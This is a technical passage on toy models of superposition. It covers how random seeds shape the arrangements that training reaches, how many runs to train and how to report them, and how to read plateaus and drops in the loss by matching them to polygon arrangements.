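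One plausible reason is that columns on a circle cannot pass one another without interfering. To get past another column, a column has to rotate through the other's direction or shrink to zero and grow again on the far side, whereas on a sphere it could go around. When two columns point in the same direction, they interfere like two weights of the same sign on a line. With biases at zero, that pair adds at least 1 to the loss, as much as leaving out a feature.

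Columns don't always need to pass one another to reach a good arrangement. If all features are equally common and equally important, the order of the columns around the circle doesn't affect the loss, and columns that repel one another can spread out without changing order. The order does matter when features differ or tend to occur together, as they did in several of the two-dimensional experiments in that paper.

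The other reason is room, and here a short calculation is possible. Suppose four features already form a square with columns of length 1, all biases are zero, and a fifth feature has a very short column of length ε. Lengthening this column improves the feature's own output and lowers H by about 2ε². In the plane, however, the column always lies between two corners of the square or directly on one. By Pythagoras, its squared dot products with those corners add up to ε². The interference goes both ways, from the corners to the new feature and back, so it costs 2ε². The saving and the cost cancel, leaving

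H = 1 + ε⁴

and the new column has no way to grow.

Now add a third hidden dimension, at right angles to the square. Let v be the part of the short column that points along it. This part interferes with nothing, and H becomes

H = 1 − 2v² + ε⁴

The loss now falls as v grows, so the extra dimension has turned the square from an arrangement where training stops into a saddle point. A random start almost always gives the fifth column some component in the new direction, which lets the run leave the square and reach zero loss.

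This fits the case of five features, which leave room in three dimensions. With more features, training can still get stuck in three dimensions, because six columns can fill all three axes in opposite pairs, and the same cancellation then blocks a seventh feature.

In much larger models, the final loss hardly depends on the seed. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds each, and the differences in loss were too small to see in their figures, so they used a single seed for most settings. The example they plot has 200 hidden dimensions and 10,000 features. With that many features, the loss is an average over so many outputs that a few badly placed columns would hardly change it.

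Different seeds can lead to different solutions even when the loss is stable. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes pairs of 64-feature toy models that differed only in their starting weights. With 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons, the two models in a pair stored partly different sets of features and spread their shared features across neurons differently. If the hidden layer can rotate freely, a rotation alone could account for the different spread across neurons, but not for the different sets of stored features.

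### When chance decides which features share a neuron

Random starting weights can also have a lasting effect on models with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have its own direction. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such models, in which some neurons still end up responding to several unrelated features. Researchers call this *incidental polysemanticity* because it results from the starting weights and the course of training and is not necessary for a low loss.

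Before training, each feature is, by chance, slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the others. A penalty that favours few active neurons can increase this difference until the feature relies on that neuron alone. If two features start out best aligned with the same neuron, both may end up relying on it. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting out best aligned with the same neuron. The expected number of such collisions is therefore about five, even though there are ten neurons for every feature.

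The outcome then depends on the signs, as in the two-feature model. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron add nothing to the loss as long as they are never active together, so training does not push them apart. A network like this may have a good loss, unlike a pentagon with a missing sixth feature, and the effect of the seed is visible only in its neurons.

For this reason, as Shi and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to several features isn't enough to show that a network has run out of dimensions. The evidence would be stronger if a decoder could recover more features from the layer than the layer has neurons.

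## How many seeds to run, and how to choose and report among them

The starting weights affect where a run ends, so a single run is weak evidence about the best arrangement. Researchers therefore often train the same model repeatedly, but the number of runs ranges from one to a thousand, and researchers differ in what they keep from the results.

Elhage and colleagues varied their protocol between experiments. For two features in one dimension, they averaged the best nine of ten runs, and for five features in two dimensions, they kept the best of several. For a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as the output, they trained 1,000 models with ten features and five hidden neurons at each sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. The typical solution often looked much like the best one, but the best solutions revealed more structure, because the optimal weights had the same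 configuration over whole ranges of sparsity.

Henighan and colleagues put more effort into each run, making 50,000 updates, each on the whole training set. The step size rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates, then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The number of updates, the full batches and the falling step size all seemed to matter. In some experiments they also trained several seeds and kept the one with the lowest training loss. These choices affected the results much less when models had more than three hidden dimensions.

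They treated the choice of training data differently, averaging the test losses over four datasets of each size because some datasets happen to be easier to memorize than others. This is sensible because it is fair to discard runs where bad starting weights made the search fail, while a dataset that is hard to memorize is part of the problem under study.

| Experiment | Runs per setting | What the researchers kept |
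|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2 features, 1 dimension | 10 | average of the best nine |
| Elhage and colleagues, 5 features, 2 dimensions | several | lowest loss, with the other runs plotted |
| Elhage and colleagues, 10 features, 5 hidden neurons with ReLU | 1,000 | lowest loss |
| Henighan and colleagues, varying dataset size | 4 datasets | average test loss |
| Chen and colleagues, 6 features, 2 dimensions | 400 | every run |
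| Neubauer and Assis, 6 features, 2 dimensions | 200 from each of two starts | every run |
| Guo and colleagues, 10,000 features | 10 for several settings, 1 for most | average and spread |

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose a single run reaches the wanted arrangement with probability p. If the runs are independent, all K of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

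1 − (1 − p)^K

Setting this equal to the confidence we want and solving for K gives the number of runs.

| Success rate of one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.003 | 998 | 1,533 |

For small p, the 95 per cent column is close to 3/p. Ten runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing an arrangement at least once only if p is at least 0.26, while 1,000 runs will probably include any arrangement that occurs in three runs per thousand.

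These numbers are for one setting. In a sweep over twenty sparsities with a 95 per cent chance of success at each, the chance of finding the best arrangement at all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 17 runs per setting when p is 0.3 and 117 when p is 0.05. The extra runs are worth doing because a setting where every seed missed the best arrangement looks just like a change in which arrangement is best.

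The formula applies only when the researcher keeps the best run. Dropping the worst of ten runs and averaging the rest removes most failures when they are rare. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of failing, about 4 per cent of the averaged runs are still expected to be failures. With a 50 per cent chance, that rises to 44 per cent, and the average loss is not typical of either the successful or the failed runs.

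### Estimating the success rate from a pilot

Nobody knows p in advance, and it changes with the sparsity, the number of features and the training method. A pilot of 20 runs gives a rough estimate, which is the fraction of runs whose final loss, computed with the exact formula, reaches the target level. If six runs reach it, the estimate is 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.54. The pilot's own setting then needs no more runs, since six have already reached the target. For planning similar settings, the cautious choice is the lower end of the interval, which calls for 24 runs per setting instead of 9.

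A pilot with no successes still puts an upper limit on p, the chance that a seed succeeds. At the 95 per cent confidence level, that limit is 14 per cent after 20 failures and 1.5 per cent after 200.

To judge which runs succeeded, we need to know which arrangement is best. Following a derivation in a notebook by Tom Henighan, Jain (2025) concludes in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models* that a pentagon is best however many features there are, which would make a hexagon a deviation to be explained. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, and the one-active-feature limit shows that such assumptions can change which arrangement is best. With six features, if every column has length 1 and every bias is zero, H is 1.95 for a pentagon, 2 for a square and 3 for a hexagon, so the pentagon is narrowly the best. When lengths and biases are free to adjust, H falls to 1.24 for the pentagon and 0.87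 for the hexagon, so the hexagon is better. If we took the pentagon as the target, we would count runs that got stuck as successes.

For denser data there may be no formula for the target loss, so the lowest loss found so far has to serve as the target. It then matters how many seeds reached it. If 40 runs out of 200 share the lowest loss, a better arrangement may still exist, but it must be hard to reach. If only one run reached it, there could easily be better arrangements that no seed has found. A rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next run finds a new arrangement as the number of arrangements seen exactly once divided by the number of runs.

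Choosing the lowest of many noisy loss measurements also biases the reported loss downward. With 1,000 test inputs, the standard error of a pentagon's measured loss is about 0.005. If 200 runs all end at the pentagon and each has its own test sample, the lowest measurement will typically be about 2.7 standard errors too low, or about 0.055 instead of 0.069. That is closer to the hexagon's 0.048 than to the true value. Computing the loss with the exact formula avoids this bias. If there is no exact formula, the selected run needs to be measured again on a new and much larger test sample.

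### Four thousand runs with six features

Neubauer and Assis ran the largest of these experiments, on models with six features and two hidden dimensions. They used 200 seeds, two kinds of initialization and ten sparsities, for a total of 4,000 runs. Their main text lists nine of the sparsities, from 0.426 to 0.993, and the tenth, 1, is in their configuration file. Each run took 20,000 steps with a step size of 0.005 and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

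Neubauer and Assis use different data from both Elhage and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Active features always equal 1. Every input has at least one active feature, and the other five are each zero with probability S. An input therefore has 1 + 5(1 − S) active features on average, and exactly one when S = 1. The same S gives different data under the original definition, where 96 per cent of inputs with six features would be empty at S = 0.993. Neubauer and Assis started with the original definition, forgot that they had, and were puzzled by their results before they changed it.

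They found the following arrangements at the lowest losses.

| Sparsity | Average number of active features | Arrangements with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 to 1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | hexagon |
| 0.938 | 1.3 | pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | 1.5 | pentagon and square |
| 0.811 | 1.9 | various squares |
| 0.671 | 2.6 | triangles and squares |
| 0.426 | 3.9 | pentagon with positive biases |

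The last rows need some caution because counting corners, which works well for sparse data, works badly here. At 0.892, the loss varied more among runs of the same shape than between the pentagon and the square. Neubauer and Assis elsewhere describe the best solutions at 0.426 as a hexagon with positive biases and a triangle that gives one feature a whole hidden dimension and makes the other five share the second.

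The runs that started from a noisy square seldom reached the hexagon. At a sparsity of 0.993, the run with the lowest loss out of 200 ended as a pentagon with one feature missing. A hexagon would have had a lower loss, so none of the 200 seeds found it, and a researcher who kept the best run would have reported the wrong optimum. By the pilot arithmetic, the chance of reaching the hexagon from this start is probably below 1.5 per cent.

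The size of the noise helps explain why dead units held back so many of these runs. The configuration file sets prior_std to 1.0. If this is the standard deviation of the noise, as the name suggests, about one bias in six started below −1. Chen and colleagues also started from a square, but with noise of only 0.01, so a start described as "a square plus noise" can be close to a square or hardly resemble one.

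The other 200 runs at each sparsity started from the same weights, those of the √2 hexagon, and used the whole training set at each step, so differences between them presumably come from the 1,024 training examples drawn for each seed. These differences could be large. At a sparsity of 0.426, some runs settled at a loss of about 0.15 and others at about 0.25. At 0.811, two runs became squares, one with nearly the highest loss at that sparsity and the other with the lowest. The word "seed" in this experiment therefore covers both the initial weights and the training data, and seeding them separately would show how much each contributes.

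Neubauer and Assis sorted their many runs by what the networks compute. Six features that are each 0 or 1 give 64 possible inputs. They fed all 64 to each network, joined the outputs into one list, and grouped networks whose lists were close. At a sparsity of 0.671, the groups differed mainly in the number of negative biases, which a drawing of the columns doesn't show. Anyone who copies this method should first line up the feature labels, because two pentagons that leave out different features give different outputs even though they are the same arrangement. Summing the squared errors over the 64 inputs, each weighted by its input's probability, also gives the exact loss, so no test sample is needed.

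### Changing the start, the step size or the optimizer

When p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is small, raising it usually takes less compute than adding seeds. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.3 reduces the runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success from 59 to 9.

The best starting point depends on the purpose of the run. Chen and colleagues started near a square so that runs would pass through high-loss arrangements, where they could watch the transitions. For their other 400 runs, they drew the starting points from a Bayesian posterior for 100 data points. Both choices suit the study of transitions, but neither shows how often ordinary random weights would lead to a pentagon. For finding the lowest loss, random columns with all biases at zero are a better default, because then no unit starts dead.

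Jain directly tested how starting weights affect the outcome. With six features, each active about 5.7 per cent of the time, some seeds ended as pentagons and others as hexagons. In a pentagon run, one feature had a high loss and received almost no gradient throughout training. Jain went back to the start of that run, replaced this feature's weights with those from a hexagon run, and trained again, which produced a hexagon. One feature's starting weights can therefore decide the outcome. But Jain reports only one such replacement, and no control in which the feature gets fresh random weights. Almost any new draw might have worked, so the weights from the hexagon run may not have been special.

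The evidence that larger steps produce more hexagons is weaker, because it comes from Neubauer's few trial runs. Comparing two methods takes far more runs than finding one good solution. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment needs about 140 runs with each step size.

Jain compared plain SGD with RMSProp, Adam and AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. SGD left features unlearned and produced no superposition at any setting Jain tried. The other three produced superposition, and whether they reached a pentagon or a hexagon depended on the combination of optimizer and seed.

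Chen and colleagues reached pentagons with SGD, so SGD doesn't fail in general. The data may be one reason for the difference. In Jain's experiment about 70 per cent of inputs are empty, and each feature is active roughly a third as often as in the one-active-feature limit. The gradients are therefore smaller, and SGD takes correspondingly smaller steps, while the other optimizers largely compensate. Training length matters too, but the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, is a poor measure of it. Chen and colleagues trained for 4,500 epochs in batches of 20 from 1,000 examples, or 225,000 steps. Neubauer and Assis trained for 20,000 epochs, which was only 20,000 steps.

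### When several solutions have the same loss

Choosing the run with the lowest loss doesn't help if very different solutions have the same loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found such solutions in a larger model related to the toy model. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers, from which a network with 1,024 hidden neurons must recover the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response, summed over all features presented one at a time.

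Changing only the learning rate drastically changed the solution but not the final loss. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the others mostly had positive ones.

This suggested a way to steer training. Jermyn and colleagues lowered all the starting biases by 1, so that no neuron fired and the gradient was zero. They then applied a little weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them back towards zero until neurons began to fire and ordinary training began. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a comparable loss. The exact starting bias hardly mattered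 as long as it was below about −√ε, where ε is the probability that a feature is active. For ε = 1/64, this threshold is −0.125.

If features are very rare, the network learns slowly, and the biases may have drifted most of the way back before it has learned much. Something similar seems to happen on a harder task, in which the network must output the absolute value of each feature. There the lowered biases also needed a high learning rate or slower decay. The absolute-value task is also an exception to the equal losses. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss on it, so choosing the lowest loss would have favoured them.

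Jermyn and colleagues tentatively think that the equal-loss solutions are separate minima rather than points connected by a path of constant loss. They argue that if such a path existed, training should have kept drifting along it after the loss levelled off, and they saw little sign of that. However, they could have missed a very slow drift.

In the small autoencoder, weight decay on the biases should also revive dead units, because it shrinks a negative bias even when the gradient is zero. This would not necessarily produce hexagons, because reviving the sixth unit of a finished pentagon would most likely give 5+, which is itself a local minimum.

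When solutions from several seeds tie, researchers need a second criterion to select among them, and it is better to choose that criterion before looking at the networks. Otherwise they will tend to pick the tidiest network, and readers will take it for the typical result.

### What the best run leaves out

The lowest loss among K runs is evidence of what the model can represent. It is the right quantity for mapping the best arrangements, though it is only an upper bound on the best possible loss. It also tends to fall as K grows, so comparing a method run with 10 seeds to one run with 100 favours the second even if the methods are equally good.

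The best solution a model can represent may differ from what training usually finds. In Neubauer and Assis's experiment at a sparsity of 0.993, the model could represent a hexagon, but none of the 200 runs that started from the noisy square reached it. The hexagon is the relevant result for claims about the geometry of optimal solutions, but the 200 failures are more relevant for predicting how a network will turn out if it is trained only once, as is normal with large models.

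Plotting every run preserves both facts and can reveal things that the minimum alone does not. The best example is an experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five are active 5 per cent of the time, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. They then changed how often one feature is active. The other four moved away from it when it was more common and towards it when it was rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two digons (pairs of opposite features), which form the square described in earlier sections, and the rare feature's column shrank to zero.

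The one-active-feature formula gives a rough value for the switching point. A regular pentagon has a loss of 0.0475 for each feature, weighted by how often that feature is active. A square has no loss for four features and a loss of about 1 for the fifth, with the same weighting. The two total losses are equal when the fifth feature is about a fifth as common as each of the others. The real pentagon can stretch to suit the rare feature, which lowers its loss, so it should remain the best arrangement down to a somewhat lower frequency.

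Some runs got stuck in local minima and ended in the worse of the two arrangements. Elhage and colleagues plotted these runs as well, and the points fell along one loss curve for each geometry, with the curves crossing at the switch. A plot of only the lowest losses would show a single line with a bend in it, and readers would have to guess the cause. With the failed runs included, the pentagon and square curves each continue past the crossing into the region where the other has lower loss. This showed directly that the switch is a crossing between two separate solutions, not a gradual change from one into the other.

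A useful report plots the final loss of every run, with horizontal lines at the known loss levels of the polygon solutions, and gives the fraction of runs at each level. It should state how many runs there were, how the researcher chose any run shown in detail, and whether that choice was based on training loss, test loss or the exact formula. Readers also need the distribution of the starting weights and biases, the optimizer, the step size and the number of steps.

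Averaging over seeds removes only the variation that the seeds cause, so a report also needs to give the training settings. Adam Jermyn repeated the main experiment of Henighan and colleagues for two hidden dimensions and found the same overall pattern. But his models began to learn general features at 20,000 training examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss peaked near 5,000 instead of near 1.01. These differences remained when Jermyn trained the models several times. Henighan and colleagues suspect that some training setting differed between the two experiments, but neither they nor Jermyn could identify it.

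### Ten thousand features

These precautions may be unnecessary in large models, at least when measuring the loss. Guo and colleagues trained models with 10,000 features, and the spread of the final loss across ten seeds was too small to see. They started with random columns of length 1 and zero biases, and trained for 30,000 steps with a new batch of 10,000 inputs at every step. They averaged the loss over the last 5,000 steps.

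A simple bound makes this less surprising. With six features, going from the hexagon to the pentagon raises the loss by 43 per cent. But if a model leaves 5,000 of its 10,000 features unrepresented, storing one more can lower the loss by at most one part in 5,000, because the unrepresented features contribute equally to it. Seeds would have to differ by hundreds of stored features for the difference in loss to be noticeable. Physical systems often fluctuate more near a phase transition, so Guo and colleagues also looked for larger fluctuations near the width at which the model begins to represent every feature. The relative spread of the loss had no peak there.

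They also compared the share of features represented. They calculated the number of represented features from the column lengths s as (Σs²)²/Σs⁴, which equals k when k columns have the same length and the rest are zero. The spread of this share over the ten seeds was also too small to see. But the formula gives the same value whichever k columns are long, so two seeds with the same share may have stored different features.

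Models wide enough to represent every feature will store the same features whatever the seed. In a narrower model with equally common features, nothing in the data favours one feature over another, so the subset it stores must be random. If two models each store half the features, and the choices are independent, only about a quarter of all features will be in both. Their losses and the shares of features they store would still match almost perfectly. The overlap should be larger when some features are more common than others, because Guo and colleagues found that models are more likely to represent the common ones. Studying particular features in such a model still requires running more than one seed and comparing the columns of their weight matrices directly.

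## Reading plateaus and sudden drops in a training run

A flat loss curve can mean that a training run has finished or that it is about to improve. Even the smallest version of the toy model produces a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss, and we can calculate the plateau's length exactly.

### One feature and one weight

Suppose the model has one feature, one hidden dimension and a bias fixed at zero. W is then a single number w, the output is w²x, and the loss is

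L = (1 − w²)²/3

Gradient descent with very small steps changes w at the rate

dw/dt = (4/3) w (1 − w²)

Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.005, one unit of time is 200 steps.

While w is small, it grows exponentially, but the loss barely changes because it depends on w². As w grows from 0.001 to 0.01, which takes 1.7 time units, the loss falls by only 0.02 per cent. In the equation's exact solution, w²/(1 − w²) grows in proportion to e^(8t/3), which gives the following times.

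| Starting weight | Time until w = 0.5 | Time for the loss to fall from 90% to 10% of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.000001 | 9.9 | 1.4 |

Each time the starting weight is ten times smaller, the plateau gets 1.7 time units longer, while the drop stays the same. The seed therefore sets the length of the plateau. If the starting weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, plateau lengths for the middle half of seeds span about one time unit, and one seed in a hundred gives a plateau at least three units longer than the median. The width of the bell curve usually affects the plateau's length more than the particular value drawn from it. A late drop doesn't mean that the solution was harder to learn.

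In the one-active-feature limit with six features, each feature is active in only a sixth of the inputs, so training takes six times as long. A column that starts at length 0.001 and meets no interference needs about 5,700 steps of size 0.005 to reach length 0.5. Someone who stopped after 4,000 steps would see a flat line and might conclude that the model couldn't learn.

### From one drop to a staircase

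The next example has two features and two hidden dimensions, with the columns at right angles and the biases at zero. Feature 1 is active in 90 per cent of inputs and feature 2 in the other 10 per cent. Each column follows the same equation as before, but at a speed proportional to how often its feature is active. If both columns start at length 0.001, the first reaches 0.5 after 5.3 time units and the second after 48. The loss starts at 0.333, drops to 0.033, stays there for about 40 time units and then drops to zero.

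The middle plateau is at a saddle point. Changing the length of column 1 raises the loss and lengthening column 2 lowers it, but column 2 is still so short that its growth has no visible effect on the loss.

Researchers first worked out this pattern, known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, for linear networks. Chen and colleagues, reviewing the earlier work, note that under some assumptions every local minimum in these networks is also a global one. Saddles can then delay a run, but it cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The singular values of the data measure how strongly particular directions of the input are linked to the output. The component with the largest singular value grows fastest, so the network learns it first, and each component produces its own drop in the loss.

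*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) calculates how far the components separate. If the two largest singular values are 1 and 0.5 and the weights start at around 0.0001, the second component is only around 0.01 when the first has grown to full size. If all the singular values are equal, the components grow together and there are no plateaus after the first.

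Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the theory to non-linear networks. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks whose hidden neurons all start dormant, with weights close to zero. A dormant neuron quickly turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error, then slowly grows. When one neuron reaches normal size, the loss drops, the active neurons readjust, and the remaining error changes. The other dormant neurons then turn towards the new error. In the standard case, the waiting time depends on minus the logarithm of the neuron's starting size, as in the one-weight model. Kunin and colleagues proved that this description becomes exact for one simple type of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but they have no general proof.

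Zhang and colleagues cover more architectures, including convolutional and attention networks. They prove that any critical point of a narrow network reappears as a critical point of a wider one, for instance with the extra units set to zero, and that a network whose units are redundant in this way stays redundant under exact gradient descent. A run that starts close to such a state can therefore behave like a narrow network for a while, until a small difference between units grows large enough to matter. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus in their simulations, and with large random weights the stages generally disappear.

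Whether the wait is logarithmic depends on how many layers start small. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that the time to leave the first saddle grows with the logarithm of 1/ε when two layers start at scale ε, and in proportion to 1/ε when three do. The toy model uses W to both encode and decode, so it behaves like a network with two small layers. Reducing the starting weight from 0.001 to 0.000001 roughly doubles its wait. With three small layers, the same reduction would make the wait about a thousand times longer. The theorem covers only the first escape and requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) finds that, in the deeper layers, one component dominates the best direction for leaving the first saddle.

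None of this explains why a toy model pauses at a square before forming a pentagon. Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of a solution by the number of hidden units it needs, but a two-dimensional toy model has only two hidden units, and the square and the pentagon each need both, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. The toy model's features are also equally common, which in a linear network would remove the later plateaus. The slow departure from a critical point does carry over to the toy model. We have to look at the experiments for the order in which the polygons appear.

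### Jumps in feature dimensionality

In a model with hundreds of features, nobody can follow the arrangement by eye. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave each feature a single number, its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of column i, Ŵᵢ is that column scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features together lie along its direction. A feature with a direction to itself has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has ½. In a regular polygon with k corners, each feature has 2/k, which is ⅖ for a pentagon and ⅓ for a hexagon.

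Elhage and colleagues followed these numbers through the training of one model with many features, all of which ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another, and some swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

In small models, the measure can't distinguish 5 from 5+, or 4 from 4+, because it depends only on W and each pair differs only in its biases. It does show the change from a square to a pentagon, when four features fall from ½ to ⅖ and a fifth rises from 0 to ⅖. The total stays at 2, the number of hidden dimensions.

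The other example in "Toy Models of Superposition" has six features in three hidden dimensions. The features form two sets of three, and those in a set are always either all active or all zero. The loss curve has distinct stages, each corresponding to a separate change in how the features are arranged. The network first learns roughly what a linear network would, then moves to a better solution that uses the ReLU. The features end up as an octahedron, in three opposite pairs with one feature from each set. This pairing makes sense because opposite features cancel when they are active together, and features from different sets are active together only by chance.

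Not every run followed this route. Some went directly to an antiprism, a shape made of two triangles twisted against each other, and others organized the features into opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which shape the network is closest to at the end of the preceding stage. The number of plateaus in a loss curve therefore depends partly on chance, even when every run ends in the same shape.

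### Thirty runs that started near a square

Chen and colleagues made the most detailed observations of jumps between polygons, using six features and two hidden dimensions. Each run started at a slightly noisy square, as described earlier, and took 225,000 steps of size 0.005. Seven of the 30 seeds had a training transition, and their appendix shows all seven runs. The losses below come from the exact formula.

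| Sequence | Runs | Loss at each plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 4++--- → 4+-- → 4- | 1 | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 |
| 4+--- → 4-- | 1 | 0.271, 0.222 |
| 4++-- → 4+- → 4 | 1 | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 |
| 4+- → 4 | 1 | 0.160, 0.111 |
| 4+ → 5 | 3 | 0.104, 0.069 |

The best-known run, which opens the paper, goes from 4++- to 4+ to 5. Chen and colleagues call it typical, but none of the seven runs in the appendix follows that sequence. It was either an eighth run from the same 30 seeds or a run from a different batch. In both cases, more than two thirds of the 30 runs never jumped, and only two of the seven in the appendix jumped twice. These eight runs include seven different transitions between arrangements. The paper also lists an eighth observed transition, from 5 to 5+, that none of these runs made.

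Chen and colleagues chose this starting point to make jumps easier to observe. Some starts must have been squares with corners already switched off, because an ordinary square has a loss of 0.111 and small gradient steps would not normally raise it to 0.264. The rate of seven out of 30 therefore applies only to this starting point, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 10 to 42 per cent.

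The run from 4++- to 5 shows what happens at each drop.

1. At 4++-, the loss is 0.153. Three corners of the square work, the fourth is switched off, and two unused features have positive biases. The network reconstructs three features.
2. At 4+, the loss is 0.104. All four corners work, and one unused feature still has a positive bias. The other has a negative bias and is probably the dead unit from the switched-off corner, with a live feature now in its place.
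3. At 5, the loss is 0.069. The last live unused feature has pushed its way in between two corners, and the square has become a pentagon. The sixth feature is left out, with a negative bias.

The first of these drops is 0.0486, as is every other drop from one square to another in the table. Each of these moves removes one plus sign and one minus sign from the label, so H always falls by 0.875. H falls by 1 because a switched-off corner, which contributed 1, starts to work, and rises by 0.125 because an unused feature that contributed 0.875 is replaced by one that contributes 1. The six transitions are therefore the same event, repeated from different starting points. The move from 4+ to 5 is a different event, with a smaller drop of 0.0354, because the new corner also adds interference.

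The starting label also predicts where each run ends. The number of live units at the start, meaning working corners plus unused features with positive biases, matches the number of features reconstructed at the end. A run starting at 4++- has three working corners and two live unused features, and it ends at a pentagon, which reconstructs five features. A run starting at 4++--- has one working corner and two live unused features, and it ends at 4-, which reconstructs three. The count gives the right ending for all eight runs. Each run stops when its label has no plus signs left, and its dead units stay dead.

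By this count, a hexagon needs six live units, so a run could reach one from a square only by starting at 4++. Chen and colleagues report no transitions out of 4++ and no jumps to a hexagon. Eight runs are too few to establish this rule, but it would be easy to test by starting many runs at 4++ and counting how many become hexagons.

Chen and colleagues also trained the 400 runs that began at posterior samples, for 5,000 epochs each, which tests whether these plateaus exist only because training began at a square. These starting points are much more varied, but the runs again spent most of their time at the loss levels of the known polygons. In both sets of runs, the estimated complexity of the arrangement tended to be higher where the loss was lower. The 400 runs are good evidence that the known polygons account for most plateaus in this model, but weaker evidence about ordinary training,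 because a posterior already favours regions near good critical points and random starting weights do not.

### How to name a plateau

For six features in two dimensions, we can identify a plateau in four steps.

1. **Match the loss.** Put the weights from a checkpoint into the exact formula and compare the result with the table of levels. In the catalogue of 18 families, the closest levels are 0.0069 apart.
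2. **Check the polygon.** Draw the columns, and measure their lengths and the angles between them. The working corners should have length 1 in a square, 1.170 in a pentagon and 1.321 in a hexagon.
3. **Check the biases.** The corners should have biases of 0, −0.282 or −0.618 respectively. An unused feature should have a bias of either one twelfth or some negative number.
4. **Check the gradient.** Calculate it from the exact loss, because the gradient from a small batch is noisy even at a critical point. It should be close to zero for every weight and bias.

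A run that pauses at a loss of 0.1045 is closest to the 0.1042 level, which belongs to 4+. The arrangement is 4+ if the drawing shows four columns of length 1 at right angles and two very short ones, and one short column has a bias near 0.083 while the other has a negative bias. If both short columns have negative biases, the arrangement is 4, which should have a loss of 0.1111, so there is an error in the loss calculation.

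A matching loss alone can be weak evidence that a plateau is at a known critical point. The 18 levels lie between 0.048 and 0.333, and losses within 0.0035 of a level cover more than 40 per cent of that range, so an unknown critical point could easily match a known label by chance. A tolerance of 0.0005 reduces the share to about 6 per cent. This tolerance requires calculating the loss with the exact formula, because even on the 5,000 test examples that Chen and colleagues used, the standard error of a pentagon's loss is about 0.002.

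Counting corners can also mislead. One method is to stretch an imaginary rubber band around the tips of the columns and count the points it touches. But a switched-off corner can have a column of almost any short length, so a 4- may look like a triangle. You can tell from the biases which columns are switched on.

A slow drift can also look like a plateau. Many training schedules reduce the step size towards zero, which flattens the loss curve wherever the run is. A loss proportional to 1/t also looks flat late in training, since it falls by only 9 per cent between steps 10,000 and 11,000. The gradient check detects the first case, because the gradient doesn't depend on the step size. To detect the second, it helps to compare two checkpoints far apart on the supposed plateau, after rotating them into alignment. At a true critical point, the working columns and their biases should agree closely,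 though the columns of dead units may differ.

If the gradient is close to zero but the arrangement matches nothing in the catalogue, the run may have reached a new critical point. We can test this by starting at the checkpoint and minimizing the size of the gradient instead of the loss. This search can settle at saddles of the loss as well as minima. If it brings the gradient to zero without moving the working columns much, there is a critical point nearby.

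Knowing which polygon a plateau corresponds to isn't always enough to predict whether the run will leave it. A curvature test shows that a pentagon is a local minimum, but the test doesn't work for squares. A practical alternative is to restart from the checkpoint several times, adding a little random noise to every parameter. If some restarts reach a lower loss, waiting or adding noise may be worthwhile. If they all return to the plateau, more training of the same kind probably won't help.

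### Do smooth curves hide many small jumps?

Large models usually have smooth loss curves. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these curves consist of many jumps, each too small to see. This is possible because in a model with 10,000 equally common features, storing one more feature lowers the loss by about one ten-thousandth of its starting value, and the drops for different features would come at different times. But the only direct evidence in their paper comes from the one model in which they tracked every feature's dimensionality.

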